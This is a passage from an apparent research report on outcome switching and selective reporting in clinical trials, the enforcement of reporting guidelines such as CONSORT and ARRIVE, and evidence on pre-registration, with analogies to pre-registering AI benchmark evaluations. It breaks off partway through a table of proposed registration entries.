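The letters stated the discrepancies and did not comment on the authors' motives. *Annals* and the *BMJ* accepted all the letters they received as online comments. *The Lancet*, which gives readers two weeks to submit letters, took an average of 150 days to print the ones it accepted. *NEJM* and *JAMA* published none. This work led to one formal correction of a trial's outcomes, in the *BMJ*.

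### What the editors objected to

The *Annals* editors complained that register entries are often vague, outdated or wrong, and said they relied mainly on protocols. *JAMA* considered register errors more a matter for the people who run the register. Other researchers have confirmed that many entries are vague. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 55 of 413 trials (13%) had registered a primary outcome too vaguely to compare with the published one. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* reports that only 44% of registered primary outcomes included both the method and the time of measurement.

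But vague entries can't be the whole explanation. The COVID-19 study made 102 comparisons in which the registered outcome was fully defined, and it found discrepancies in 45 of them, none of which the authors had justified. And COMPare used the register only when there was no public protocol from before the trial, which was the case for all five *Annals* trials.

The *Annals* editors were therefore checking papers against documents their readers could not see. One published paper stated that its protocol was available on request, but when COMPare requested it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* then corrected the statement. In April 2016, the journal began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had planned before COMPare raised the matter.

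Some trial authors also appealed to private documents. In a companion paper on their replies, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) quote a team who had sent *The Lancet* a protocol with a different primary outcome from the one in the register. For another trial, COMPare found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registers and a protocol, all from about the same time. Investigators with several plans can point to whichever one fits the results. A private check by an editor still has some value, as an attestation does, but readers need to know which documents the editor compared.

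Editors at *Annals* and NEJM also argued that the discrepancies did not affect the conclusions. The *Annals* editors wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". In letters that Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues posted online, NEJM's editors said they had found no "clinically meaningful discrepancies".

In some cases they were probably right. COMPare criticised the hepatitis C trial ASTRAL-1 because its authors had planned a primary outcome, the number of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects, but presented it as a secondary one. The paper still reported that one patient out of 624 had stopped, so it is hard to see how this could have misled a doctor. A kidney cancer trial in NEJM is more troubling. Its authors reported only 4 of 10 planned outcomes and acknowledged leaving out only 2 of the other 6, according to Retraction Watch's *Top journals give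 mixed response to learning published trials didn’t proceed*. The missing results included anxiety and depression after six months, which a patient choosing between two cancer drugs might well want to know about.

When editors judge each omission by its importance, readers have to trust those judgements without seeing the omitted results. COMPare argued that a lenient policy also protects the minority of investigators who do mean to mislead.

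NEJM also rejected the letters on the grounds that it had no space for every secondary outcome and that interested readers could make the comparison themselves. Lack of space is a poor excuse when authors add an average of 5.4 unplanned outcomes to each paper and online appendices can hold the rest. Few readers have several hours to spend making the comparison for every paper they read.

PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for high blood pressure, made the best argument. It replied that its outcomes had been fixed before unblinding, when investigators learn which patients received which treatment. A change made before then can't be a response to the treatment's results, so it carries much less risk of bias. CONSORT still requires authors to declare it. Readers can't tell whether a change was harmless unless the paper gives the date and the explanation.

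NEJM also sent journalists a document that listed six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of ASTRAL-1. Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six, and said that in one case the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. They accepted two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they had reported. They were judging their own work, but they had published the coding sheet for every trial, and both the editors and the trial authors had a strong motive to look for more mistakes.

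COMPare also added two outcomes after its own study had begun: the share of trials with any discrepancy in a primary outcome, and the share with a public protocol from before the trial began. The team declared both additions in its paper, as it had asked trial authors to do. An experienced trialist who commented on Retraction Watch's interview with Goldacre thought COMPare wanted to suppress unexpected findings, and asked whether it would have objected to Fleming's discovery of penicillin. Goldacre replied that investigators may report anything they like as long as they label it as unplanned.

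NEJM stated that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", which may be the most useful remark in the correspondence for anyone designing a standard. Readers who saw the journal on a public list of endorsers would have assumed the opposite. Goldacre and colleagues suggested that CONSORT keep separate lists of journals that endorse the guideline and journals that enforce it. Readers who saw an AI company's signature on a disclosure standard would likewise not know whether the company enforced it.

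### The American duty to post results

Switching affects trials that reach a journal, but investigators can also leave a disappointing trial unpublished. In the US, a 2007 act and the 2016 rule that implements it address this. As Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains, the sponsors of most trials covered by the law must submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's primary completion date, roughly when they collect the last data on the primary outcome. They must do so whether the results are good or bad, and whether or not the product reaches the market.

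In practice, the law took effect for trials due to report after January 2018, according to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a Bennett Institute website that lists overdue trials and their sponsors. In a 2020 study of 4,209 trials that were due to report, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that sponsors had submitted results on time for 41%, and either on time or late for 64%.

In 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported that 29.6% of the trials it had analysed lacked the required results. This appears to be an improvement on the 36% implied by the 2020 study, but King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the FDA did not disclose which period it had examined or how many of the trials concerned drugs and how many devices. Readers need this information to interpret the figure.

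The law allows severe penalties. RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* puts the maximum fine at $10,000 a day until the sponsor corrects the violation. The government can also withhold research grants or bring civil and criminal cases, according to Mondaq's *FDA sends notices to more than 2,200 sponsors*.

On 30 March 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to be missing results or had not completed the register's quality checks. The letters asked for voluntary compliance. If all of these trials were in violation and drew the maximum fine, the fines would total over $30 million a day.

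Formal action has been rare. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and 8 formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* calls enforcement sporadic. When the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to do more, the agency agreed to publish the preliminary notices but refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. The FDA has continued to send letters since the March reminders, including noncompliance letters to the companies Duchesnay and Addex in October, as Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*.

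A missing result is much easier to detect than a switched outcome. The register holds each trial's completion date and results, so a computer program can list every overdue trial. This is how the Oxford website can cover thousands of trials. If AI developers had to register each planned benchmark run with a date, outsiders could find unreported scores just as easily, but they would still depend on someone with authority to act on the list.

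### What CONSORT 2025 added

The latest revision of CONSORT calls for more of the information that such checks require. Hopewell and colleagues ran a three-round survey, starting with 317 people who included statisticians, editors and patient representatives, and then held a meeting of 30 experts. They added seven items, rewrote three and removed one. They also grouped registration, access to the plan, data sharing and conflicts of interest in a new section on open science.

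Several of the additions have close counterparts in the disputes over AI benchmarks.

| New or revised in CONSORT 2025 | Counterpart for a benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Where readers can find the statistical analysis plan, as well as the protocol | The scoring rule and number of attempts that the developer fixed before the run |
| Where and how others can get the patient-level data and the analysis code | Item-by-item results and the harness code |
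| The authors' financial and other conflicts of interest | Who paid for the benchmark and who owns it |
| Important changes after the start, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses, with reasons | Benchmarks, metrics or settings that the developer added or replaced along the way |
| How the investigators handled missing data, and how many participants each result covers | How the tester scored unfinished items, and how many items the score covers |
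| How the investigators actually delivered the treatment | The effort, tools and computing that the model actually used |

The item on missing data would cover cases like ARC Prize's unfinished test of o3, where the score depended on how the tester treated the unanswered puzzles.

The 2010 item on changes covered changes to outcomes. The new version also covers unplanned analyses, which an investigator can use to get a better result from the same outcome. However, authors now have to report only "important" changes, and the dispute with *Annals* was largely about who decides what is important.

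It is too early to know how well authors will follow the 2025 version of CONSORT. For earlier versions, Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations that covered 16,604 trials. Trial reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 checklist items than those in other journals. But journals that endorse a guideline may also have more careful editors and attract more careful authors, so the guideline may not explain the whole difference. Authors can also neglect a guideline that their journal endorses. Ten of the 12 journals in Shang and colleagues' sample endorsed CONSORT, but authors stated that they had followed it in only 61 of the 362 papers.

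### Who compares the plan with the paper

Public plans made it easier for outsiders to check trial reports. The evidence on Study 329 came from a company's files through the courts, whereas five graduate-entry medical students and their supervisors could check 67 trials using documents that were mostly easy to find online. The plans did not stop investigators from switching outcomes, because in most cases nobody compared the paper with the plan before publication, or nobody acted on the discrepancies. *JAMA* and *Annals* both told COMPare that they checked for discrepancies, yet 16 of the 18 trials they published in those six weeks needed a letter.

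Outsiders would struggle to do this work routinely. COMPare planned to continue beyond the first six weeks but stopped because of the workload and the rejections. It was the only one of the 89 surveys in the 2023 review whose team tried to correct the papers they criticised. Language models could probably do much of the comparison now, which would reduce the workload but would not make editors less reluctant to publish the findings.

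A journal can check more easily than an outsider can, because an editor who notices a mismatch only has to ask the authors to explain it, while an outsider has to be nearly certain before making a public accusation. The editor can also hold back the paper until the authors answer. Randomised trials have tested whether checklists or prompts to reviewers get editors to use this power.

Having only one plan would also help. The 2023 review recommends that researchers designate one public document as the version of record and refer to it in every other document. COMPare's hardest cases involved conflicting information in a register entry, a protocol and sometimes a second register.

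AI developers mostly announce their scores in their own model reports and blog posts, which no independent editor reviews before publication. If a developer registered its planned tests, the first person with a reason to compare the plan with the results would usually be an outsider, and by then the scores would already be in the news.

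## Randomised trials of ways to enforce reporting rules

To test several ways of making authors follow reporting guidelines, researchers have randomly assigned manuscripts to a new editorial procedure or the usual one. Random assignment makes it unlikely that more careful authors or a general change in habits explain a difference between the groups. Asking authors for a checklist and reminding peer reviewers what to look for both had very little effect. Papers improved more when a trained person read them and told the authors exactly what was missing, but the trials showing this are small.

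### A checklist that nobody compared with the paper

The ARRIVE guideline lists what a report of an animal experiment should contain. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) describes the IICARus trial, which randomised 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. The journal handled half of them as usual. For the other half, it told authors that their paper could not advance until they returned a completed ARRIVE checklist giving the page that covered each item. In practice, staff asked twice and then let the paper through anyway, and nobody compared the checklists with the papers.

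Assessors who did not know which group a paper belonged to scored the 672 accepted papers (340 in the usual group and 332 in the checklist group) on 38 items. No paper met all of them. The median paper reported 36.8% of the relevant items in the usual group and 39.5% in the checklist group. Only one item clearly improved: the share of papers describing how the animals were kept, such as their food and lighting, rose from 52.1% to 74.1% (the 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the counts, is about 15 to 29 points). Authors can easily add such details at the last minute. Only 5 papers in the usual group and 3 in the checklist group reported all four of the measures that matter most for bias (randomisation, blinding, sample size and excluded animals).

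"One item out of 38" slightly understates the effect. Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect large changes in single items, such as a rise from 30% to 50%, and corrected strictly for testing so many. In the checklist group, 29 items were more common and 6 were less common, so the request probably helped a little on most items. But the median time a manuscript spent in the editorial office rose from six days to nine.

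The effect was probably small because many authors ticked checklist items that their papers did not properly report. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) cites earlier research on CONSORT in which the submitted checklist agreed with the published paper for only one of six studies. Refusal to fill in the checklist does not explain the small effect, because only 31 of the 332 authors failed to send one.

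### Prompting the reviewers

Peer reviewers already read the manuscript, so a journal can ask them to check the reporting with little extra effort. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested this in two trials. In CONSORT-PR, reviewers of clinical trial reports at seven journals got an extra email that listed and briefly explained ten important, often neglected CONSORT items, with instructions to ask authors for anything missing. SPIRIT-PR used the same approach for trial protocols submitted to *BMJ Open*, with ten items from SPIRIT, the equivalent guideline for protocols.

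A third trial, PRE-REPORT, targeted outcome switching. Jones, Adams and colleagues, in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, recruited 13 medical journals. All began with their usual procedure and changed to a new one in random order (a stepped-wedge design). Under the new procedure, reviewers received a sheet, which handling editors could also see, listing the trial's registration date, the date enrolment began and the primary outcome registered when enrolment began. Reviewers therefore did not have to search the register themselves, whereas the COMPare team had done so.

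| Trial | Published papers | Measure | With the prompt | Without it | Estimated difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-PR | 243 | Share of ten items reported | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 (95% interval −2.6 to 8.0) |
| SPIRIT-PR | 178 | Share of ten items reported | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 (95% interval −5.2 to 6.3) |
| PRE-REPORT | 173 | Papers whose primary outcome matched the register | 40% | 38% | −6 (90% interval −27 to 15) |

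CONSORT-PR and SPIRIT-PR show fairly conclusively that the reminder had at most a small effect. Even at the top of the confidence intervals, it would have added less than one item in ten to the average paper. The protocols in particular had much room for improvement, since they reported fewer than half of the items.

The reminder led reviewers to criticise more reporting items, 308 compared with 197 in the other group. But authors corrected only 56% and 53% of these respectively, and some of the reviewers' effort went into papers that the journals then rejected. Editors could have insisted on the remaining corrections before accepting a paper, but evidently they often did not. Speich and colleagues add that reviewers are unpaid, already have a high workload and may know the guidelines no better than the authors do.

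PRE-REPORT is much less conclusive. The raw percentages favour the sheet by 2 points, while the statistical model gives 6 points against it, presumably because the model allows for differences between journals and over time. Converted to the usual 95% level, the interval would run from about −31 to 19 points, so the sheet could have helped considerably or done harm.

Many papers in PRE-REPORT also could not have passed. A trial counted as a match only if it had registered a clear primary outcome before enrolling anyone, and 56 of the 173 published trials had registered late or not at all. Reviewers can ask authors to restore a dropped outcome, but they can't fix late or missing registration. Among the 117 published trials registered in time, 67 (57%) reported a matching outcome. The editors could still have rejected the trials registered late, but they published 49 of the 135 they received.

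### A trained checker who writes to the authors

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, had one person check manuscripts at *BMJ Open* for eight core CONSORT items. The checker was Blanco, a doctoral student who had worked on reporting guidelines for two years. He used the manuscript authors' own checklist to find the relevant passages and listed what was missing. One request was to state the exact method of generating the random sequence, with a model sentence from the CONSORT guidance. The editor sent this list to the manuscript's authors in the decision letter, alongside the ordinary reviews.

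The trial included only 24 manuscripts, 12 in each group. The average score rose from 4.35 to 7.01 items out of 8 in the checked group and from 4.85 to 5.68 in the other group. After adjustment for the starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (95% interval 0.31 to 2.58). Authors revised nine of the checked manuscripts, and six of these reached the full score. The check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript.

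*BMJ Open* rejected six of the 24 manuscripts, three from each group, so these had no final score. Blanco and colleagues gave each of them 8 minus its starting score because they considered rejecting a badly reported paper an editorial success. This rule is odd, since a paper that started with 2 items ends up with 6, but it didn't create the effect. The difference was larger for the 18 revised papers alone, at 1.75 items (0.80 to 2.75). It disappears (0.03, −1.45 to 1.63) only if the three rejected papers in the checked group would not have improved at all and the three in the usual group would have reached a full score. That is hard to believe, because no revised paper in the usual group did so.

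In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned papers at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* to receive a statistical reviewer, a suggestion that the ordinary reviewers use an enclosed guideline, both or neither. They analysed 115 papers using a quality scale from 36 to 180. Adding a statistician raised the score by 5.5 points (95% interval 4.3 to 6.7), while suggesting the guideline raised it by 0.9 (−0.3 to 2.1). The statistician's effect is clear but modest, slightly more than moving one of the scale's 36 items from the lowest mark to the highest. It is also not purely an effect on reporting, because a statistician can get authors to improve the analysis itself.

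In 2011 the same group tried again. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues tested an additional review specifically for missing guideline items. Speich and colleagues count this trial, together with Blanco's, as evidence of a strong improvement. Blanco and colleagues, who include Cobo, call the 2011 trial's effect slightly positive and smaller than expected. The more modest description is probably safer, because it comes partly from Cobo, who led the trial.

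### The checklist at the Nature journals

In May 2013, the Nature journals began requiring life sciences authors to complete a checklist when revising a paper. The 2019 study of this change, which was not randomised, compared papers from before and after it with papers on similar topics in other journals, and checked whether they addressed the same four measures against bias as in IICARus. Among animal studies in the Nature journals, the number that addressed all the relevant measures rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189, or 16.4% (95% interval 11.6% to 22.6%). In the other journals, the number was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 afterwards.

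Authors could satisfy the checklist by stating that they had not taken a measure, and much of the improvement came from such statements. Before the change, 8 animal studies in the Nature journals reported using blinding and 3 reported not using it. Afterwards, the numbers were 42 and 73. The experiments improved much less than the reports did, but readers could now tell which ones lacked blinding.

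The improvement was much larger than in IICARus, although both journals used a checklist. Hair and colleagues point to the substantial involvement of editors at the Nature journals. Greater attention to the subject among staff and reviewers may also have contributed, and the comparison journals were mostly less selective. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, which compared *Nature* with *Cell*, found no significant change at either journal in how often papers stated the animals' sex. Even with editors involved, only one in six animal studies in the Nature journals addressed all four measures.

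### Why the checker probably made the difference

In Blanco's trial, one person was responsible for the check. Authors could often satisfy the resulting requests by adding a sentence, and they wanted the editor to accept their paper. At *PLOS ONE*, nobody was responsible for the check. In the reviewer trials, busy volunteers were asked to do it but could ignore the task, and authors could often ignore the requests they did receive.

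Editors could hold up a paper in all of these trials, so that power was not enough by itself. In PRE-REPORT, they also had the evidence in front of them. They lacked a specific, already written request and an easy way to tell whether the authors had met it. Nobody has tested whether Blanco's requests would have worked without an editor who could hold up the paper, since the trial introduced the checker and the requests together and left the editor's power in place.

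A trained checker probably improves reporting more than a reminder does, though perhaps by only a few percentage points. In Blanco's trial, a checker improved reporting by 1.43 items out of 8, or 18 percentage points, with an interval from 4 to 32. The reminder in CONSORT-PR improved it by 2.7 points. The difference is about 15 points, but its 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 30, and the two trials used different items.

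The evidence for extra expert review also comes mostly from one group of researchers. Cobo led the 2007 and 2011 trials, co-authored Blanco's, and was one of the two scorers in both the 2007 trial and Blanco's. The scorers did not know which papers had received the extra check, which limits the risk of bias. Still, an independent team should repeat the experiment with several checkers at several journals, because Blanco may have been unusually good at checking papers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled two trials of statistical reviewers and found a gain of 0.58 standard deviations (95% interval 0.19 to 0.98), but the same team ran both trials at *Medicina Clínica*.

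### Checks by software and AI

Software has had mixed results. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (2016) describes a randomised trial of an online tool for authors revising a paper. The tool did not make the published reports more complete, according to Speich and colleagues. Blanco and colleagues cite another trial in which a writing aid led to a moderate improvement.

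Other tools help the people who check reports. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a study in which junior researchers used an online tool based on CONSORT to assess 119 trial reports. They identified incomplete reporting more accurately than the usual peer review had. More recently, Brown, Vorland and colleagues had people annotate 100 trial protocols and the 100 matching results papers using 119 questions about reporting, then used language models to make the same assessments. *Artificial intelligence tools for automating assessments of reporting guideline adherence* is a plan for a systematic review of such tools.

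These studies tested whether tools can find gaps, but authors also have to fix them. In the reviewer trials, authors left unfixed nearly half of the gaps that reviewers found. If AI checkers sent more comments through the same process, many of those would probably go unanswered too. The main advantage of AI checkers is saving staff time. *PLOS ONE* published about 5,000 animal studies a year at the time of IICARus, and at 87 minutes each, checking them would have taken about 7,250 hours, or four full-time jobs. A language model could draft similarly specific requests in minutes and check the revised paper against them. An editor would still have to refuse to publish until the authors had answered.

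*Use of an Open Science Checklist and Reproducibility of Findings*, by Dewi, Rethlefsen and colleagues, describes a plan for a newer trial that would randomise manuscripts at *The BMJ* and *BMJ Open* to peer review with or without an open science checklist, and measure whether the findings can be reproduced. Reproducibility is closer than completeness of reporting to what the reader of a benchmark score needs.

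### A company that publishes its own report

An AI company that signs a disclosure standard and fills in the checklist itself, with no editor to satisfy, is in much the same position as the authors at *PLOS ONE*. Its disclosures would probably improve slightly, mostly in details that are easy to supply and do not make the model look worse.

The company could appoint its own checker. It could afford to, since even the largest developers publish far fewer model reports than a journal publishes papers. The checker would need a short list of items to check and the authority to delay the announcement until the team behind each score had answered. An employee may find it hard to delay colleagues who have a launch date, whereas Blanco had no stake in the papers he checked.

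Benchmark owners and large customers have a power similar to an editor's. A benchmark owner can refuse to list a score until the developer states the model version and the number of attempts, just as ARC Prize kept o3's unfinished run off its leaderboard. A large customer can refuse to buy without the same information, but neither can stop the developer from publishing the score in its own blog post.

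The medical trials also provide little evidence about organisations with a commercial reason to leave something out. Companies sponsored only 12 of the 243 trials in CONSORT-PR. In Blanco's study, companies had initiated 2 of the 24, and both were in the group without the checker. Most authors who responded to his requests were probably academics who had forgotten a detail or did not know they should include it. It would be harder to get disclosure from a company that has decided not to say how many variants it tested.

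The timing of a check also affects which omissions can be fixed. Just before publication, a developer can still add the name of the harness or the reasoning effort, because it already has that information. But it cannot produce a plan it never wrote or a record of discarded runs it never kept, just as the authors in PRE-REPORT could not register their trials retrospectively. Someone would have to check for the plan and the record-keeping before testing starts. To tell whether the report's statements are true, a checker also needs access to the logs or a repeat of the test by outside evaluators.

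The finding about the Nature journals should carry over more easily to benchmark claims. A form that accepts "not done" lets developers answer honestly when they have skipped a check. That answer is more useful to readers than a blank, which could mean that the developer did not check for contamination or that it checked and disliked the result.

The owner of a busy leaderboard could test much of this directly by sending a list of specific requests to a random half of its submitters. Suppose disclosure varied between submissions about as much as reporting varied between papers in the medical trials, with a standard deviation of roughly 20 points. About 40 submissions would then give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Blanco's, and about 200 would give the same chance of detecting an improvement of 8 points.

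## Comparisons of pre-registered and ordinary studies

Researchers have compared pre-registered studies in psychology and economics with ordinary ones. A short registry entry seems to change little, but a detailed plan may help. Studies that a journal accepts before the results exist report far fewer positive findings.

### Three levels of commitment

The least demanding form of pre-registration is a register entry that gives a study's title and main outcome. The American Economic Association opened a register for randomised trials in 2013. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, call its required fields skeletal and note that about half of the researchers who use it attach no detailed plan. A researcher who registers only "health outcomes" can later report whichever measure of health improved.

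A pre-analysis plan goes further than a register entry by setting out how the researchers will define each outcome, which data they will exclude and which statistical model they will use. Psychologists usually mean such a plan when they say "pre-registration", while economists may mean only the register entry.

In a registered report, a journal's reviewers examine the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. The researchers commit to their plan and don't need a positive result to get published. In 2013, *Cortex* became the first journal to accept registered reports, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*.

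An AI developer could make similar commitments, such as announcing that it will test a model's coding ability or filing the exact benchmarks, harness and scoring rule. The equivalent of a registered report would be an outside tester promising, before anyone knows the score, to publish it.

### Registered reports in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The 52-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is not due to chance.

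It could partly be due to selection. Researchers may choose a registered report when they expect a negative result, because the format guarantees publication, or when they want to repeat an earlier study that they doubt. A simple formula shows how much this could explain. If a share t of the hypotheses are true, and a study's power is its chance of detecting a true effect, then at the usual 5% threshold:

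share of positive results = t × power + (1 − t) × 5%

Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%. If half of the hypotheses are true, the formula gives 42.5%, so the 44% in registered reports is about what honest reporting would produce. The 96% in ordinary papers is much harder to explain, because a power of 80% would yield only 80% positive results even if every hypothesis were true. If power was 80%, at least 16 points of the 52-point gap must have some other cause, such as unpublished failures, analyses that authors adjusted until they worked, or mixed results that authors described as support.

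Scheel and colleagues also consider it plausible that reducing these biases caused the difference. Their comparison does not show which part of the format matters, since registered reports combine a detailed plan, early review and guaranteed publication. Comparisons of ordinary pre-registered psychology studies with unregistered ones have given mixed results, which suggests the plan alone does not account for most of the difference.

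### Registration and detailed plans in economics

Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until a result counts as statistically significant. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles about randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They counted a trial as pre-registered if its authors registered it before it ended. Of the 314 articles, 83 reported pre-registered trials, and 44 of those had a pre-analysis plan.

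One of their methods uses the z-statistic, which is an estimated effect divided by its standard error. A result is significant at the 5% level if the size of its z-statistic, ignoring the sign, is above 1.96. If researchers push results over that threshold, too many will fall just above it and too few just below. Among results close to the threshold, the share above it was only about 2 percentage points lower in pre-registered trials than in the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.449).

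Another method estimates how many times more likely a significant result is to be published than a non-significant one. A ratio of 1 would mean that both are equally likely to be published.

| Trials | Articles | Publication ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Not pre-registered | 231 | 1.67 |
| Pre-registered | 83 | 1.65 |
| Pre-registered, with a plan | 44 | 1.38 |
| Pre-registered, without a plan | 39 | 2.09 |

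Registration alone made almost no difference, but trials with a plan had a lower ratio than those without. The share of results just above the 5% significance level was also about 10 percentage points lower with a plan, though the shares did not differ in this way at the more lenient 10% level.

This is limited evidence for plans because it compares trials that had one only with other pre-registered trials. In the test of results near the significance threshold, trials with a plan did not do significantly better than trials that were never pre-registered. Trials with a registration but no plan had the worst ratio in the table. Registering a trial is unlikely to make researchers more selective, so the pattern probably reflects differences between the researchers who chose each option, or chance in a small sample. Brodeur and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory because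 their own registered plan did not include it.

Brodeur and colleagues could measure some of the differences between authors. Trials in the five most prestigious journals were 25 percentage points more likely to be pre-registered, and single authors were less likely to pre-register. Adjusting for such characteristics did not change the main result, but nobody can adjust for how careful an author is. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the link between plans and credible results might not hold if journals made plans compulsory. A rule would bring in authors who write as little as it allows. The same could happen in AI, because the first developers to register their tests would probably be those with the least to hide.

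Registration alone probably achieved so little for several reasons. Only 29 of the 83 articles described trials that were registered before they began. About a third of the results in the pre-registered articles concerned outcomes missing from the register entry, and in eight articles every result did. There was also less to improve than in other kinds of economics research. The same method gave a publication ratio of 4.72 in earlier research on instrumental variables, a technique for estimating causal effects without an experiment. Benchmark claims may have more room for improvement than these trials did, because developers can choose from so many settings and results.

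### Departures from the plan

A detailed plan protects readers only if the authors follow it or declare their changes. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the first articles to earn a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, between 2015 and 2017. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans, four because they could not tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plans lacked basic details such as the statistical analysis.

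Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plan completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 (89%) had at least one departure that the authors did not fully disclose. The most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies), and either kind of change can turn a negative result into a positive one.

Many departures were harmless. One team planned to test 80 children but recruited 81 by mistake, and this counted as a departure even though the team reported it. Claesen and colleagues may also have missed some changes, because they gave authors the benefit of the doubt whenever a plan was too vague to compare with the article. They disclosed that they had not pre-registered their own study.

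Later research found much the same in studies that record the brain's electrical activity. The Transmitter reports that Peter Clayson's team at the University of South Florida found 385 pre-registered studies, of which 92 had led to published papers. Only 15 of the 92 had fully followed their plan. The sample included registered reports, so journal review of a plan does not guarantee that authors will follow it. Clayson thinks most departures come from lack of time, not dishonesty.

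The other 293 studies had no published paper yet. Some may still be in progress, and others may have failed or produced unwelcome results. Without the registrations, nobody outside those laboratories would know these studies existed.

A more serious dispute concerned a 2023 paper about pre-registration by Protzko and colleagues, *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*. According to UC Santa Barbara, one of the universities involved, four laboratories had spent six years discovering and repeating 16 new findings, using methods that included pre-registration and large samples. One of the four lead investigators, Brian Nosek, directs the Center for Open Science, which promotes pre-registration. The centre announced the paper under the title *The reforms are working*.

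The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. It had investigated for more than seven months after a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer, according to *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. The retraction notice, reproduced in part in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), cites a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", although the paper had said otherwise. The notice also states that the authors chose outcomes and analyses when they already knew the data.

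The retraction shows that parts of a project can be pre-registered even when its headline claim is not. It does not show that pre-registration makes findings less reliable. An AI company could similarly register every benchmark run separately and still choose afterwards how to combine them into a claim such as "the best model for coding". The plan therefore has to cover the headline claim as well as the runs behind it.

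### Early steps in AI evaluation

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a protocol that builds pre-registration into AI testing. It has six phases:

1. Set the goals, including what decision the test should inform.
2. Choose the test methods and specify the analysis.
3. Write a project plan and file everything so far in a time-stamped repository.
4. Run pilots and collect the data.
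5. Carry out the planned analysis and any further checks.
6. Draw conclusions and file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

Testers may revise earlier choices, but the original plan stays on file so that readers can see what changed. Testers can make the plan public or show it only to a trusted third party.

No one has yet tested whether the protocol reduces selective reporting. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with five existing studies, which they fitted to the protocol afterwards, and one hypothetical case. They justify it by citing the effectiveness of pre-registration in other fields, but the evidence for that is mixed unless a journal has accepted the study in advance. The protocol's second phase does at least require a full analysis plan, the feature of pre-registration that looked most useful in economics.

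In STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which findings would overturn their conclusions about a model, and whether they registered these conditions in advance. A company that has not fixed a danger threshold before the run can see a score of 44% and then decide that only scores above 50% are worrying.

Hardly anyone seems to publish such commitments. *PRML tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims* reports that the pre-registration field in the Evaluation Cards database was filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks. That means none, since even one entry would have rounded to 0.2%. The paper is a proposal seeking funding for software to fill this gap, so its author has a reason to stress it. The field may also miss plans that exist, because Reuel and colleagues take their benchmark information automatically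 from published sources, which would not include a developer's internal plan for a run.

Some researchers who study AI testing pre-register their own work. Angulo and colleagues fixed their codebook, analysis and reliability threshold before two outside coders assessed what 41 documents disclosed. On five of the variables, the answers varied enough for agreement to be informative. Three of these met the threshold, and two, including one on acquired contamination, did not. The abstract reports both failures. If the team had not set a threshold beforehand, it could have chosen a lower one or left out the two variables without readers knowing.

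### What a developer could register

The company in the invented claim, which is about to launch Model A, could file a form with seven entries before the final test runs.

| Entry | What the company fixes before the run | What it can no longer do unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version customers will get, and the procedure if that version changes | Quote the score of an internal version |
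| Benchmarks | Every benchmark in the comparison, with the exact subset of items | Drop the ones on which Model A does badly |
| Harness | Version, prompt and tools, for competitors' models too | Adapt the setup after seeing a score |
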